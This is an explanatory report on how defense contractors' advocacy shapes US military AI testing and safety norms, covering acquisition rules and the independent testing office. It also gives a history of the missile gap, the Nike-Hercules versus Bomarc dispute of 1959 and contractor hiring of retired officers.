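# How defense contractors' public advocacy shapes safety norms for military AI

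## How the US military buys and tests AI, and where companies can influence the rules

Defense contractors are companies that sell goods or services to a military. They include the five large traditional US suppliers, known as the primes (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman), as well as software firms and AI laboratories with military contracts. Many of these companies also engage in public advocacy. They use essays, books, advertisements, interviews and testimony to legislators to argue about how governments should buy weapons, how much testing a weapon needs and what limits should apply to its use.

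Some of that advocacy concerns safety norms, meaning shared expectations about how a military tests, limits and supervises its weapons. AI has made these norms more important. *The Business of Military AI*, a study from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, reports that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for 2026 (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). That figure covers whole drones and vehicles, not only their AI, but excludes AI in other weapons and in intelligence work.

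### From a stated need to a fielded drone

One hypothetical example is a small attack drone for the US Army, with software that recognizes armored vehicles in camera images. Once a soldier launches it, the drone can choose a vehicle and strike it without further approval.

The Army begins by stating what it needs. Until recently, a council of senior officers from across the services also had to validate these requirements. The Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* directed the council to stop, as far as the law permits, and left the decision to each service. A company that convinces the Army it needs a drone that picks its own targets, rather than one steered by a pilot, influences every later step.

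Because this drone selects its own target, it comes under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. As Toh and Ayoub explain, the directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once an operator switches it on. A drone that waits for a soldier to confirm the target is semi-autonomous. The policy permits autonomous weapons but requires senior Pentagon officials to review the design before development starts, and to ask whether commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Some systems are exempt, and officials can waive the review in urgent cases.

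The Army then chooses a purchasing route and a type of contract. The slowest route is for large programs, and a faster one, the middle tier of acquisition, is for prototypes and rapid fielding. The contract may be an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules, including the law that requires competition for government contracts. The Army and the company can negotiate everything, including who owns the data and the software. If the prototype succeeds, the Army can move straight to production with the same company, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* explains. Use of these agreements has grown quickly, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them one of two default methods for buying software.

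The developer tests the drone next. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines developmental testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) as work by contractors and the government that gives feedback on a design before initial production. For the drone, this means training the recognition software on labeled images, measuring its errors and flying early models. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the later, operational testing of AI-enabled systems, government testers must hold back a set of test data that shares no examples with the training data, and they may not show it to the developer. Otherwise the company could tune the software until it passed, and a high score would be little evidence of how well the drone handles new scenes.

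Operational testing puts the drone in the hands of ordinary troops under realistic conditions. The Army's own test organization runs these trials. Above it stands the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent overseer of operational testing, which Congress created in 1983. For a major program, U.S. Code's *Title 10* gives the director considerable power:

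- Testing cannot start until the director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing.
- Employees of the company that makes the weapon may not help conduct the test, unless the military plans to have them operate or maintain the weapon in combat as well.
- An assessment that rests only on simulation or on design documents does not count.
- The director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same text as the Secretary of Defense.
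- Full production has to wait until the testing is complete and the report has arrived. Before then the Army may buy only a limited first batch, partly to supply the tests.

A cheap drone may escape most of these requirements, which apply to major defense acquisition programs, the largest and most expensive ones. DOT&E can put smaller efforts on its oversight list, but in February 2026 that list held only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff in the office warned that the services could use fast acquisition routes to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. Even for a major program, the law holds back only full production, so the Pentagon can still send a weapon into operation early. If it does, the director's only duty is to report as soon as practicable.

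Before the Army decides whether to field the drone, military lawyers check it against the laws of war. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must also verify that troops can use it in accordance with those laws. If the Army fields it, commanders decide where and when to use it.

### Why testing costs time

Companies often complain that testing is slow. Simple arithmetic shows why some of the delay is hard to remove.

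Suppose the Army will accept the drone only if it picks a wrong target in fewer than 1% of attacks. Call the true failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95% confidence choose *n* so that a drone with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have no more than a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

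If *p* is 0.01, the test requires 299 trials without a failure, and if *p* is 0.001, it requires 2,995. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so a standard ten times stricter needs about ten times as many. At ten realistic attacks a day, 299 trials take a month and 2,995 take most of a year.

These figures assume that the drone never fails during testing. If it fails once, the testers need 473 trials to support the same claim about a 1% failure rate. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the maximum the Army asked for, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

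The result also applies only to the drone as tested, in the conditions of the test. If the company later retrains the recognition software to spot a new type of vehicle, the update may well improve the drone, but it can also change how the software handles images it used to read correctly. The 299 clean trials tested only the old version. Engineers can argue that some of that evidence carries over, but they need more tests to support this, and the formula does not account for it. The Department of Defense manual therefore calls for testers to evaluate changes from model updates or performance drift after a system enters service.

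A new environment creates a similar problem. If only 15 of the 299 trials took place in fog, and all 15 succeeded, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate in fog is below about 18%. An army that moves the drone from a dry test range to a foggy coast knows much less about its reliability than the headline figure suggests. The trials may also not be independent. Ten flights over the same field in one afternoon share the same light and weather, so they provide less information than ten flights on different days and in different places.

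Major weapons programs expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and GAO traces much of the trouble to unrealistic initial plans. Tests then expose the problem, and people blame the test phase, but the evidence above does not prove that testing is the main reason weapons arrive late. GAO recommends that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated short cycles and make more use of digital models of the weapon. Simulation can reduce the number of live flights if testers have checked the simulator against real flights.

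The Pentagon does not yet have settled procedures for testing some kinds of AI. The 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until methods for testing them mature. The military has not waited for those methods before pursuing generative AI. Toh and Ayoub describe a successful entry in a January 2026 Pentagon contest for directing drone swarms that would use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones.

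### Who can change a safety norm

How easily a norm changes depends on the form it takes.

Laws are the hardest rules to change. Both houses of Congress must pass a change and the president must sign it, or Congress must override a veto. The process leaves a public record and gives opponents several chances to object. Congress has amended the section on operational testing many times since 1989 but has kept its central condition that full production cannot begin until testing is complete.

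Department policy is much easier to change, because the Secretary of Defense or an official with delegated authority can alter it with a signature. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists 40 major updates to purchasing and testing documents between October 2019 and April 2026. Some of those documents are only guidance, which programs are generally free to ignore.

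A defense secretary can also change a law's effect without changing its text. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth told DOT&E to drop everything the law did not require and to do the rest with 30 civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of programs on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, and attributes the drop to several factors. The director's legal powers over major programs stayed the same. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of smaller and classified programs.

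Contracts can also set norms, though only for the parties that sign them. Testers need access to an AI system's training data and model, and under the 2024 manual they should work with program managers to get that access written into contracts. If the company keeps the rights to the data and model, the Army may own a drone that its testers cannot fully examine. A supplier can also include its own usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its AI model. The military may respond by demanding an any-lawful-use clause, which lets it use the model for any purpose the law allows.

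Habits are the least visible kind of norm. Commanders and operators are generally supposed to check a target that AI software proposes before anyone fires. Toh and Ayoub warn that they may become too willing to accept the software's recommendations, which would weaken the norm even if no written rule changed. Companies can affect these habits through the screens they design, the training they provide or how confidently they describe their products.

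A company that wants a looser rule may therefore need to persuade only one secretary, whereas persuading Congress would take years. A company that wants a stricter rule can also lobby the secretary, but the next secretary can reverse the change just as quickly.

### How companies reach the people who decide

Public advocacy is only one channel, and companies usually combine it with others:

- Public advocacy addresses officials, voters and investors at once. One example is *The Defense Reformation*, a 2024 essay in which Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, called for faster and less regulated military buying.
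- Lobbying is direct contact with officials. In 2025 Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million on it, RTX $10.6 million, Palantir $4.4 million and the drone maker Anduril $1.7 million, by Toh and Ayoub's figures.
- Donations support candidates. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies and their employees gave about 60% more in 2024 than in 2022 to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy.
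- Advisory posts let executives help to write recommendations. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired a national commission on AI, and Congress wrote more than 100 of its proposals into law in 2021.
- Hiring moves people in both directions. Christian Brose went from staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee to chief strategy officer at Anduril, while Michael Obadal left Anduril and became undersecretary of the Army.
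- Contract terms settle data rights, access for testers and permitted uses for one product at a time, mostly out of public view.

Companies use these channels at the same time, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one. For example, an official who seems persuaded by an essay may have already heard the same argument from a lobbyist in private.

### When advocacy counts as influence

A company's advocacy counts as having shaped a norm if the company requested a change before the rule changed, the new rule matches the request in substance, and other causes are not enough to explain the change.

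Dates and documents can usually settle the timing. Comparing substance takes more judgment. A call for "speed" will match almost any reform, but a request for a particular contract form or exemption can be compared with the rule's text. Ruling out other causes is hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the company's campaign.

Other transaction agreements show how hard it is to tell whether a contractor's advocacy changed policy. In 2023 Sankar told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should become more comfortable using them, and two years later Hegseth made them a default for software. Hegseth might have issued the same order if Sankar had never testified. Congress had first allowed the Pentagon to use such agreements in 1989. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained in 2001 that regulation was driving businesses away, and in 2015 one of his successors,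 Ash Carter, opened a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley to speed up deals. China's technical progress and the war in Ukraine gave officials further reasons to hurry.

Even without a common cause, a company's request can come before a matching rule and have no effect on it, because companies pay attention to what officials want and often ask for changes that are already likely. Companies also ask for many things, so some requests will match later policy by chance. Conversely, a campaign may succeed by stopping a rule that officials would otherwise have written, which leaves no new text to compare.

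Some evidence can help show whether a company influenced a rule. The rule may repeat the company's own wording, an official may credit the company, or officials may reverse a settled position soon after a campaign begins. A provision may also benefit a few suppliers in a way that the general case for speed does not explain. When officials reject something a company openly asked for, the rejection shows a limit to its influence.

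## The missile gap and the contest between Nike and Bomarc, 1957 to 1961

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. Politicians and newspapers called this supposed lead the missile gap. It did not exist, but people in the Air Force, Congress, the press and the missile industry used it to argue that the government should buy more weapons, and sooner. Because so many of them made the same argument, it is hard to tell how much the contractors' advocacy added.

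A separate dispute in 1959 gives clearer evidence. The Army had the Nike-Hercules missile for shooting down Soviet bombers, and the Air Force had the Bomarc. Boeing, which made the Bomarc, promoted it openly.

### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

The missile gap grew out of an earlier scare about aircraft. In July 1955 American attachés at a Soviet air show saw 28 Bison bombers fly past. Air Force intelligence officers reasoned that the Soviets must have about twice as many, and by 1956 the official US forecast had risen to 500 bombers within four or five years. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection of histories published by the CIA, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how CIA economists undermined that forecast by studying the numbers on the bombers' tails. They found planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but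 none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so the true output was about half its estimate.

Air Force officers disputed this. They thought the sample of tail numbers was too small. The Air Force also had a reason to prefer the higher figure, since a large Soviet bomber fleet helped justify a large American one.

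On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On October 4 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. Kaplan found no solid evidence behind this estimate. In his account, Air Force intelligence had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. CIA analysts accepted the figure because few of them doubted that the Soviets wanted a large nuclear force.

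That month, a panel under Rowan Gaither gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on early warning and protecting civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The panel also warned that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear arm, before they took off. *The Washington Post* soon published the gist under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival." Kaplan writes that the panel's members could not have known how little evidence supported the official missile estimates.

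The Air Force adopted only some of the advice. It spread its bombers across more bases and planned to keep some in the air at all times, and both measures strengthened its case for more and newer aircraft. It resisted building underground shelters for the bombers. Officers argued that shelters might cost $10 billion or more and might not protect the planes from radiation, but Kaplan thinks they objected mainly because shelters would have weakened the case for the other two measures.

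### A missile maker takes its case to the CIA

By the summer of 1958, CIA scientists had reason to doubt the forecast. They tracked Soviet test flights by radar and other sensors and had counted only six ICBM launches.

Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, believed the true number was much higher. Convair was the division of General Dynamics that made the Atlas, the first American ICBM, and a large Soviet missile program would make a large Atlas order more likely. Lanphier was a famous wartime pilot with friends throughout the Air Force, and he had worked for Stuart Symington when Symington was Secretary of the Air Force. Symington was now a Democratic senator who hoped to become president. Lanphier told him that CIA staff were misleading their own director, Allen Dulles, and in August Symington brought Lanphier to Dulles's office to repeat the claim.

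Dulles had a committee from several agencies investigate, and it found nothing to support Lanphier's claims. Its best guess was that his sources in Air Force intelligence had included tests of shorter-range missiles in their count, since the same American radar in Turkey could also detect those.

Lanphier had a sensible reason to doubt the count of six Soviet tests. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 test flights before it was ready for service. Six were far too few if the Soviets were about to field 100 ICBMs, so either the test count or the missile forecast had to be wrong. Over the following months, CIA analysts came to doubt the forecast instead, and they were right.

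Symington took the matter to Eisenhower on August 29. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that he openly named Lanphier as a Convair executive who had accompanied him. In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington argued that Dulles had greatly underrated Soviet missiles and that American programs were therefore inadequate. Eisenhower answered that Symington's sources could not know everything senior officials knew. He did not mention the U-2, a secret spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956.

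### Forecasts, and what the satellites found

The published figures were much higher than the secret ones. In July 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop published a year-by-year forecast, which he said came from US intelligence. *The Growing Missile Gap* (Phillips, 1959), a magazine article by the retired Army general Thomas Phillips, repeated the forecast, with 1,500 Soviet ICBMs against 130 American ones in 1962, and 2,000 against 130 in 1963. Phillips also passed on a claim by the editor of *Aviation Week*, an aerospace trade magazine, that the Soviets were already making more than 15 ICBMs a month. In October 1959 Alsop repeated the 1,500 to 130 ratio, but for 1963.

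Defense Secretary Neil McElroy added to the confusion in early 1959 when he told senators that the Soviets might soon lead by three to one in working ICBMs, only days after he had insisted that there was no gap. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* pointed out that people used the term for three different gaps: in technology, in the missiles each side had now and in the missiles each side would have later. McElroy was talking about the last of these, and he also said that American bombers and other weapons would make up for a temporary shortage of missiles.

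A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, announced a lower estimate. Gates explained that analysts had previously estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, but now estimated how many they probably would build. The Arms Control Association argues that the older method compared unlike things by setting the largest possible Soviet force against the number of missiles the United States actually planned to buy.

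Symington suspected a political motive, and the newspaper report *Soviet Power Data Juggled to Balance Budget Symington Says* gives his accusation in its headline. He continued to claim that the Soviets were producing more than three times as many missiles. Dulles told the Senate that the method had changed, but that the CIA also had better evidence of what the Soviets were doing.

The table compares three forecasts with the number of launchers that the CIA later concluded had existed. Alsop counted missiles and gave one figure per year. The other columns show the number of missiles on launchers at midyear.

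| Year | Alsop, July 1958 | Joint intelligence estimate, February 1960 | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 500 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 1,000 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 1,500 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 2,000 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

Other histories give similar totals. Day's *Of myths and missiles* also counts four Soviet ICBMs, while the Arms Control Association counts two deployed by the end of 1960. The United States had its first working ICBM in September 1959 and never had fewer deployed than the Soviets during the supposed gap.

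For 1960 and 1961, the Air Force's figures fell within the range of the joint estimate, and the State Department also favored the high end of that range, so Air Force bias cannot explain the whole error. The Army and Navy estimated about 50 missiles by mid-1961, which was lower but still far too high. Nearly all the agencies assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy the missile they were testing, the SS-6. But the SS-6 needed enormous support facilities and could not stay fueled for long, so the Soviets deployed it at very few sites and waited for better designs. The Air Force exceeded the joint range only for later years. In August 1960 it forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the CIA favored 400 and the Army and Navy 200.

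John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president in 1960, made the missile gap a campaign issue. Day shows that Dulles briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles that July, which disproves the common story that nobody told him the facts until he took office. In October Kennedy was still saying that the Soviets would be ahead in the early 1960s. Day notes, however, that intelligence officials could not yet rule out the Air Force's view, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

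It was hard to prove that the missiles didn't exist, because analysts could respond to each empty photograph by suggesting that they were somewhere else. Two intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command claimed in briefings that the Soviets had hidden them in barns and medieval monasteries. The first successful flight of the CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that the huge missile force was a bluff. By September satellites had covered enough ground for the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still several times too high.

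### Who made the claim and who gained from it

Air Force intelligence officers supplied the highest official estimates. Within the government, the Air Force stood to gain the most from them, because a large Soviet missile force was its main argument for thousands of missiles of its own. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and so had the opposite interest. Many officials therefore discounted their low forecasts, which turned out to be the most accurate.

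Democratic politicians spread the claim, which gave them an argument against a Republican administration. Many of them seem to have believed it, since they usually heard only the Air Force's figures. Alsop gave newspaper readers even larger numbers. He also reported that the claim had collapsed, four days after the agencies revised their estimate in September 1961.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also benefited from the belief in a missile gap. He boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and according to the Arms Control Association, he told his son that the real number mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

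Contractors spread the claim of a missile gap and benefited from it, but they mostly did not originate it. Lanphier is the clearest example of someone at a contractor who pressed the claim, but he did so eight months after the official estimate of 500 missiles, and he apparently relied on Air Force sources. He later argued the case in public too, and Time magazine treated one of his speeches as support for Eisenhower's private suspicion that overzealous missile makers were stirring up demand for their products.

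Time's *Atlas at the Gap* describes supporters' case for using the Atlas missile to close the gap. They pointed out that nine of its last eleven test flights had succeeded and that it could carry a larger bomb than its planned successor, the Minuteman. The test flights were evidence of progress, but weak evidence of reliability. By the same arithmetic as for the drone tests, two failures in eleven flights meant testers could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 47%.

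Other people from industry helped lower the estimates. In August 1959 a panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, with members from Sylvania and Space Technology Laboratories, told Dulles that the Soviets were testing at a deliberate pace and had no crash program. American missile makers also explained to CIA analysts what it took to put an ICBM into service. From this the analysts calculated that a Soviet force of 500 ICBMs would need up to half a million construction workers, which would be very hard to hide. Two years later the Hyland panel, with several new members, concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads.

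Contractors who worked mainly as analysts could also pass on Air Force figures without knowing that other agencies disagreed. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its national estimates to contractors, including RAND, an Air Force-funded research institute. RAND's strategists then relied on Air Force numbers. Some assumed 150 or 250 Soviet missiles in their calculations instead of 500 and thought this was cautious, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

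Fear of Soviet missiles changed what the government bought. Bird and Bird credit the shock of the Soviet ICBM and Sputnik with new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. The government bought more missiles, as Convair wanted, but Sputnik, the official estimates and an election campaign would all have pushed policy the same way without Lanphier.

### Nike-Hercules against Bomarc

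The air-defense dispute went back to 1945. According to the Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Missiles in Air Defense 1944-1964*, an official history, the Army Air Forces (later the Air Force) withdrew that year from the research project that led to Nike and asked Boeing to study a similar missile for their exclusive use. By 1959 the country was paying for both projects.

The two weapons were at very different stages when Representative William Minshall of Ohio compared them in a House debate on June 3, 1959 (Congressional Record, 1959). The Army's Nike-Hercules, which had a range of about 80 miles and a nuclear warhead, was in service at about 50 batteries. The Air Force's Bomarc A had taken years longer than planned, had not reached its intended range of 200 miles and had no working site. It had shot down slow targets, including an old bomber flying at 300 miles an hour, but had failed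 in its only attempt against a supersonic one. A second version, Bomarc B, had barely begun to fly, though the Air Force hoped it would reach 400 miles.

Boeing advertised Bomarc to several audiences. In the May 1959 issue of Air Force Magazine, whose readers included officers and others in the aviation business, it said each new Bomarc base "will protect thousands of square miles" and cited its 13 years of work on missiles. In a recruiting advertisement for engineers and scientists, Boeing called Bomarc the nation's longest-range defense missile and said it was "now in volume production" for bases under construction.

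Minshall complained about another advertisement, a full page that had appeared in publications across the country. He thought it would lead uninformed readers to believe that Bomarc was already in place and ready to defend their homes. He called the effort the most professional sales campaign that Congress and the public had ever faced, and blamed salesmen "in and out of uniform" for it. The wording in *Air Force Magazine* was more careful than his complaint suggests, because it used the future tense, "will protect". However, Boeing told readers how much ground a base would cover without disclosing that the missile had not yet hit a supersonic target.

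The House was deciding whether to buy Bomarc B before anyone had fully tested it. Its Appropriations Committee had already cut $162.7 million and wrote that it would have approved the whole sum, and more, if it had been sure the system would work. The bill still contained $200 million to buy missiles and $84.6 million to test them. Minshall wanted to delete the purchase money and keep the test money. He had lost 11 to 8 in committee and announced that he would try again before the full House. No law then required independent operational testing before full production, as the law now does for major programs, so members had to argue weapon by weapon over whether testing should come before buying.

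The Air Force argued for defense in layers, with Nike-Hercules close to the target, Bomarc farther out and fighter aircraft beyond that. It thought the Soviets might send bombers after a first wave of missiles, so a weapon against bombers would keep its value. Minshall answered that the first wave would disable Bomarc B before the bombers came, because it depended on SAGE, a network of computer centers that guided air defenses, and nobody planned to protect those centers against missile attack. He also expected ICBMs to become the main threat well before the Air Force had Bomarc B in quantity.

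Daniel Flood, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, called Bomarc "as phony as a $3 bill" and claimed that Boeing now ran Washington, as General Motors once had. His evidence was the size of Boeing's contracts, which showed how much money was at stake but not that the company had improperly influenced anyone. In the same speech, Flood asked for money to keep the Army at 900,000 soldiers, and cuts to Bomarc would have helped pay for it.

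The rivalry was useful to Congress because members could judge Boeing's claims against a competing missile already deployed, and because the Army and the Air Force each had a motive to expose weaknesses in the other's weapon. Congress would have found it harder to question a company that sold the only missile of its kind.

### The decision of June 9, 1959

On June 8 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, briefed the president for a meeting on the two missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for that day, Killian summarized the Pentagon's thinking as he understood it. The main reason to keep Nike-Hercules was that it was "a proven weapon now available." Bomarc B would come later and have a range of 250 miles, well short of the 400 that Minshall had heard. Bomarc A did not seem worth further thought. Eisenhower was annoyed that a choice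 between two weapons had reached him at all, and he took it as a sign of weak leadership at the Pentagon.

The next day he met McElroy, senior officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force, Killian and others. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference* (1959) lists what he approved:

- The Army would finish its planned purchase of Nike-Hercules and place it at the sites already chosen, as well as at some additional bomber bases.
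- The Air Force would finish buying Bomarc A, and would deploy a minimum number of Bomarc B missiles along the eastern, northern and western edges of the country. It would put none in the interior.
- The Air Force would improve SAGE along those edges, at a cost of about $250 million, and cut it back elsewhere.

The State Department's fuller *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for June 9 puts the overall saving at about $1.3 billion, from a $3.8 billion program. McElroy said he had considered canceling Bomarc, and that anything smaller than the new plan would not be worth keeping. He kept the missile partly because Canada had recently chosen it for its own air defense, and he did not think the United States could abandon it without seriously damaging relations with Canada.

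Boeing had advertised a missile that would protect huge areas, and a few weeks later the government cut the program by about a third. Nobody in the memoranda mentions the advertising. The participants cited the lower estimate of Soviet bombers, the growing threat from Soviet missiles, the cost and the promise to Canada. Boeing's campaign may have helped to preserve support for Bomarc in Congress, but the promise to Canada is enough to explain why Eisenhower did not cancel the program. The missile entered service later in 1959 and remained in use until 1972.

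The belief in a missile gap probably hurt Bomarc, because it drew attention and money away from defense against bombers. The loss was only partial for Boeing, which was also working on a new ICBM, the Minuteman. The same recruiting advertisement that praised Bomarc invited engineers to work on the Minuteman.

### Retired officers on company payrolls

Congress also wanted to know whether contractors gained influence by hiring people from the armed forces. In June 1959, Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois published a count, reported in Time, showing that 88 of the 100 largest contractors employed a total of 721 former officers with the rank of colonel or above. Lockheed had 60, General Dynamics 54 and Boeing 30.

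Representative Alfred Santangelo of New York had already tried to discourage the practice by proposing to bar military contracts for any company that employed a general who had been on active duty within the previous five years. The House rejected his proposal by only 147 votes to 125.

A House subcommittee under F. Edward Hébert of Louisiana then sent 840 questionnaires and held hearings from July to September to find out whether former officers had solicited business for their new employers. Hébert objected to companies that "enlist names for the sake of contacts," but not to hiring officers for their brains. *Time* found the industry angry. Executives replied that most retired officers worked as engineers, planners or managers, and that they could steer a company away from projects with no military value. They added that no single officer could award a contract, since hundreds of officials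 had to agree before the Pentagon bought a weapons system. One manufacturer said that members of Congress, acting on behalf of companies in their districts, put far more pressure on the Pentagon than retired officers did.

The October 1959 issue of Air Force Magazine carried a special report on the hearings, alongside advertisements from contractors such as the helicopter maker Kaman. The subcommittee eventually counted more than 1,400 retired officers at the top 100 contractors, 261 of them generals or admirals. Its total was higher than Douglas's partly because it included majors and lieutenant colonels. In 1960 the House passed a bill to withhold retirement pay from retired officers who sold to the Pentagon too soon after leaving the service, but the Senate did not act on it.

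These counts measure only the opportunity for influence. A retired colonel who designs engines counts the same as one who calls old friends about a contract. The focus on sales was also narrow. Lanphier did not need to solicit an order from anyone in the military when he could ask a senator he had once worked for to take him to the head of the CIA. Staff still move between companies and government, and the effects of those moves are hard to measure for the same reason.

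### Eisenhower's warning

On June 3, 1959, the day of the House debate on Bomarc, a reporter asked Eisenhower about complaints he had reportedly made privately to senators about a "munitions lobby." *The President's News Conference* (American Presidency Project, 1959) records his answer. He did not think he had used the phrase in public, but he linked companies' heavy advertising for particular products to political and financial pressure, and concluded that "something besides the strict military needs of this country" was starting to influence decisions. He named no company, but another reporter had just asked him about Nike-Hercules and Bomarc, so his listeners could easily guess what he meant.

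Eisenhower returned to the subject in his farewell address on January 17, 1961. He accepted that the country needed a permanent arms industry, but he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex." The term referred to the combination of a large military and a large arms industry, which was new in American peacetime. He also warned that a scientific and technical elite might capture public policy.

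Eisenhower's phrase "or unsought" fits the missile gap well. General Dynamics would have profited from the scare even if Lanphier had stayed silent, because the Air Force and the Democrats were already making the company's case. Boeing sought influence for Bomarc but got less than it wanted.

Eisenhower's farewell address created no rule. He left it to alert and informed citizens to keep the arms industry in check, but during the missile gap the public had lacked the most important facts. He had kept some of them secret himself to protect the U-2.

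### How far the comparison with an AI race goes

Some officials and companies now say that the United States is losing an AI race to China. Several problems with the missile gap claim also apply to this one, although the earlier false alarm is not evidence that the current claim is wrong.

A "lead" in AI is as ambiguous as the missile gap was. It can mean better research, more computing power or more AI used by troops, and a country may be ahead in one and behind in another. It is still easy to overestimate a rival by comparing everything it might build with only what one's own government has budgeted for. The people with the best access to the evidence may again benefit from an alarming answer, and a rival may exaggerate its abilities as Khrushchev did.

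The comparison with AI fails because satellite photographs could settle the argument over missiles, but they cannot show how good military software is. An ICBM of the 1950s needed a launch pad, heavy transport and a great deal of construction, and analysts expected to find it near a railroad. Once satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, even the Air Force could not keep the argument going for long. Satellites can also find data centers and drone factories, so some parts of an AI race can be counted. But a government can copy a program onto thousands of drones without building anything new, and an update can make the same drones much better or worse overnight.

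Outsiders can test AI models that a company sells or publishes, which they could not do with a Soviet missile, but they cannot test a secret military version. The US Army may need hundreds of trials to support one claim about its own drone, and it has no way to run those trials on a Chinese drone.

Lanphier depended on friends in the Air Force for his information, and Dulles could check it against radar data that the government controlled. An AI company, by contrast, often knows more about the technology than the officials it is trying to persuade. That makes its advice more valuable than Lanphier's, but its mistakes or exaggerations are harder to catch.

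## The Sergeant York gun and the independent testing office, from 1983 to the cuts of 2025

When the House debated the Bomarc missile in 1959, it had to choose between the claims of Boeing and the Air Force and those of the Army, which had a rival missile. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to give it an independent judgment of new weapons. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the office's civilian posts. Contractors had money at stake in both the creation of the office and the cuts, but there is little public evidence that they tried to influence either decision.

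### Who tested weapons before 1983

Before 1983 the Army, Navy and Air Force each ran the operational tests of their own weapons. Their testers were separate from the offices that bought weapons, but both groups answered to the same chiefs, who usually wanted the weapon. The Pentagon also had a central test official, who worked for the head of research and engineering, the person in charge of developing new weapons.

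A group of senators, including Democrat David Pryor and Republican William Roth, argued that this arrangement led to easy tests and flattering reports. They wanted Congress to hear about bad results before it paid for full production. Supporters of independent testing often cite the M16 rifle. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) recounts that troops received the rifle without adequate testing and it failed in combat.

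Pentagon officials opposed the new office, saying that the services already tested their weapons properly and that another layer of review would add cost and delay. Contractors had reason to dislike a tester who could hold up production, but their position is harder to establish because accounts of the dispute concentrate on the Pentagon's objections.

The Senate approved the proposal by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The law took effect on November 1, 1983, but the Reagan administration left the director's job empty until April 1985. The first director, John Krings, had been a test pilot at McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker whose weapons he would now judge.

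### The Sergeant York gun

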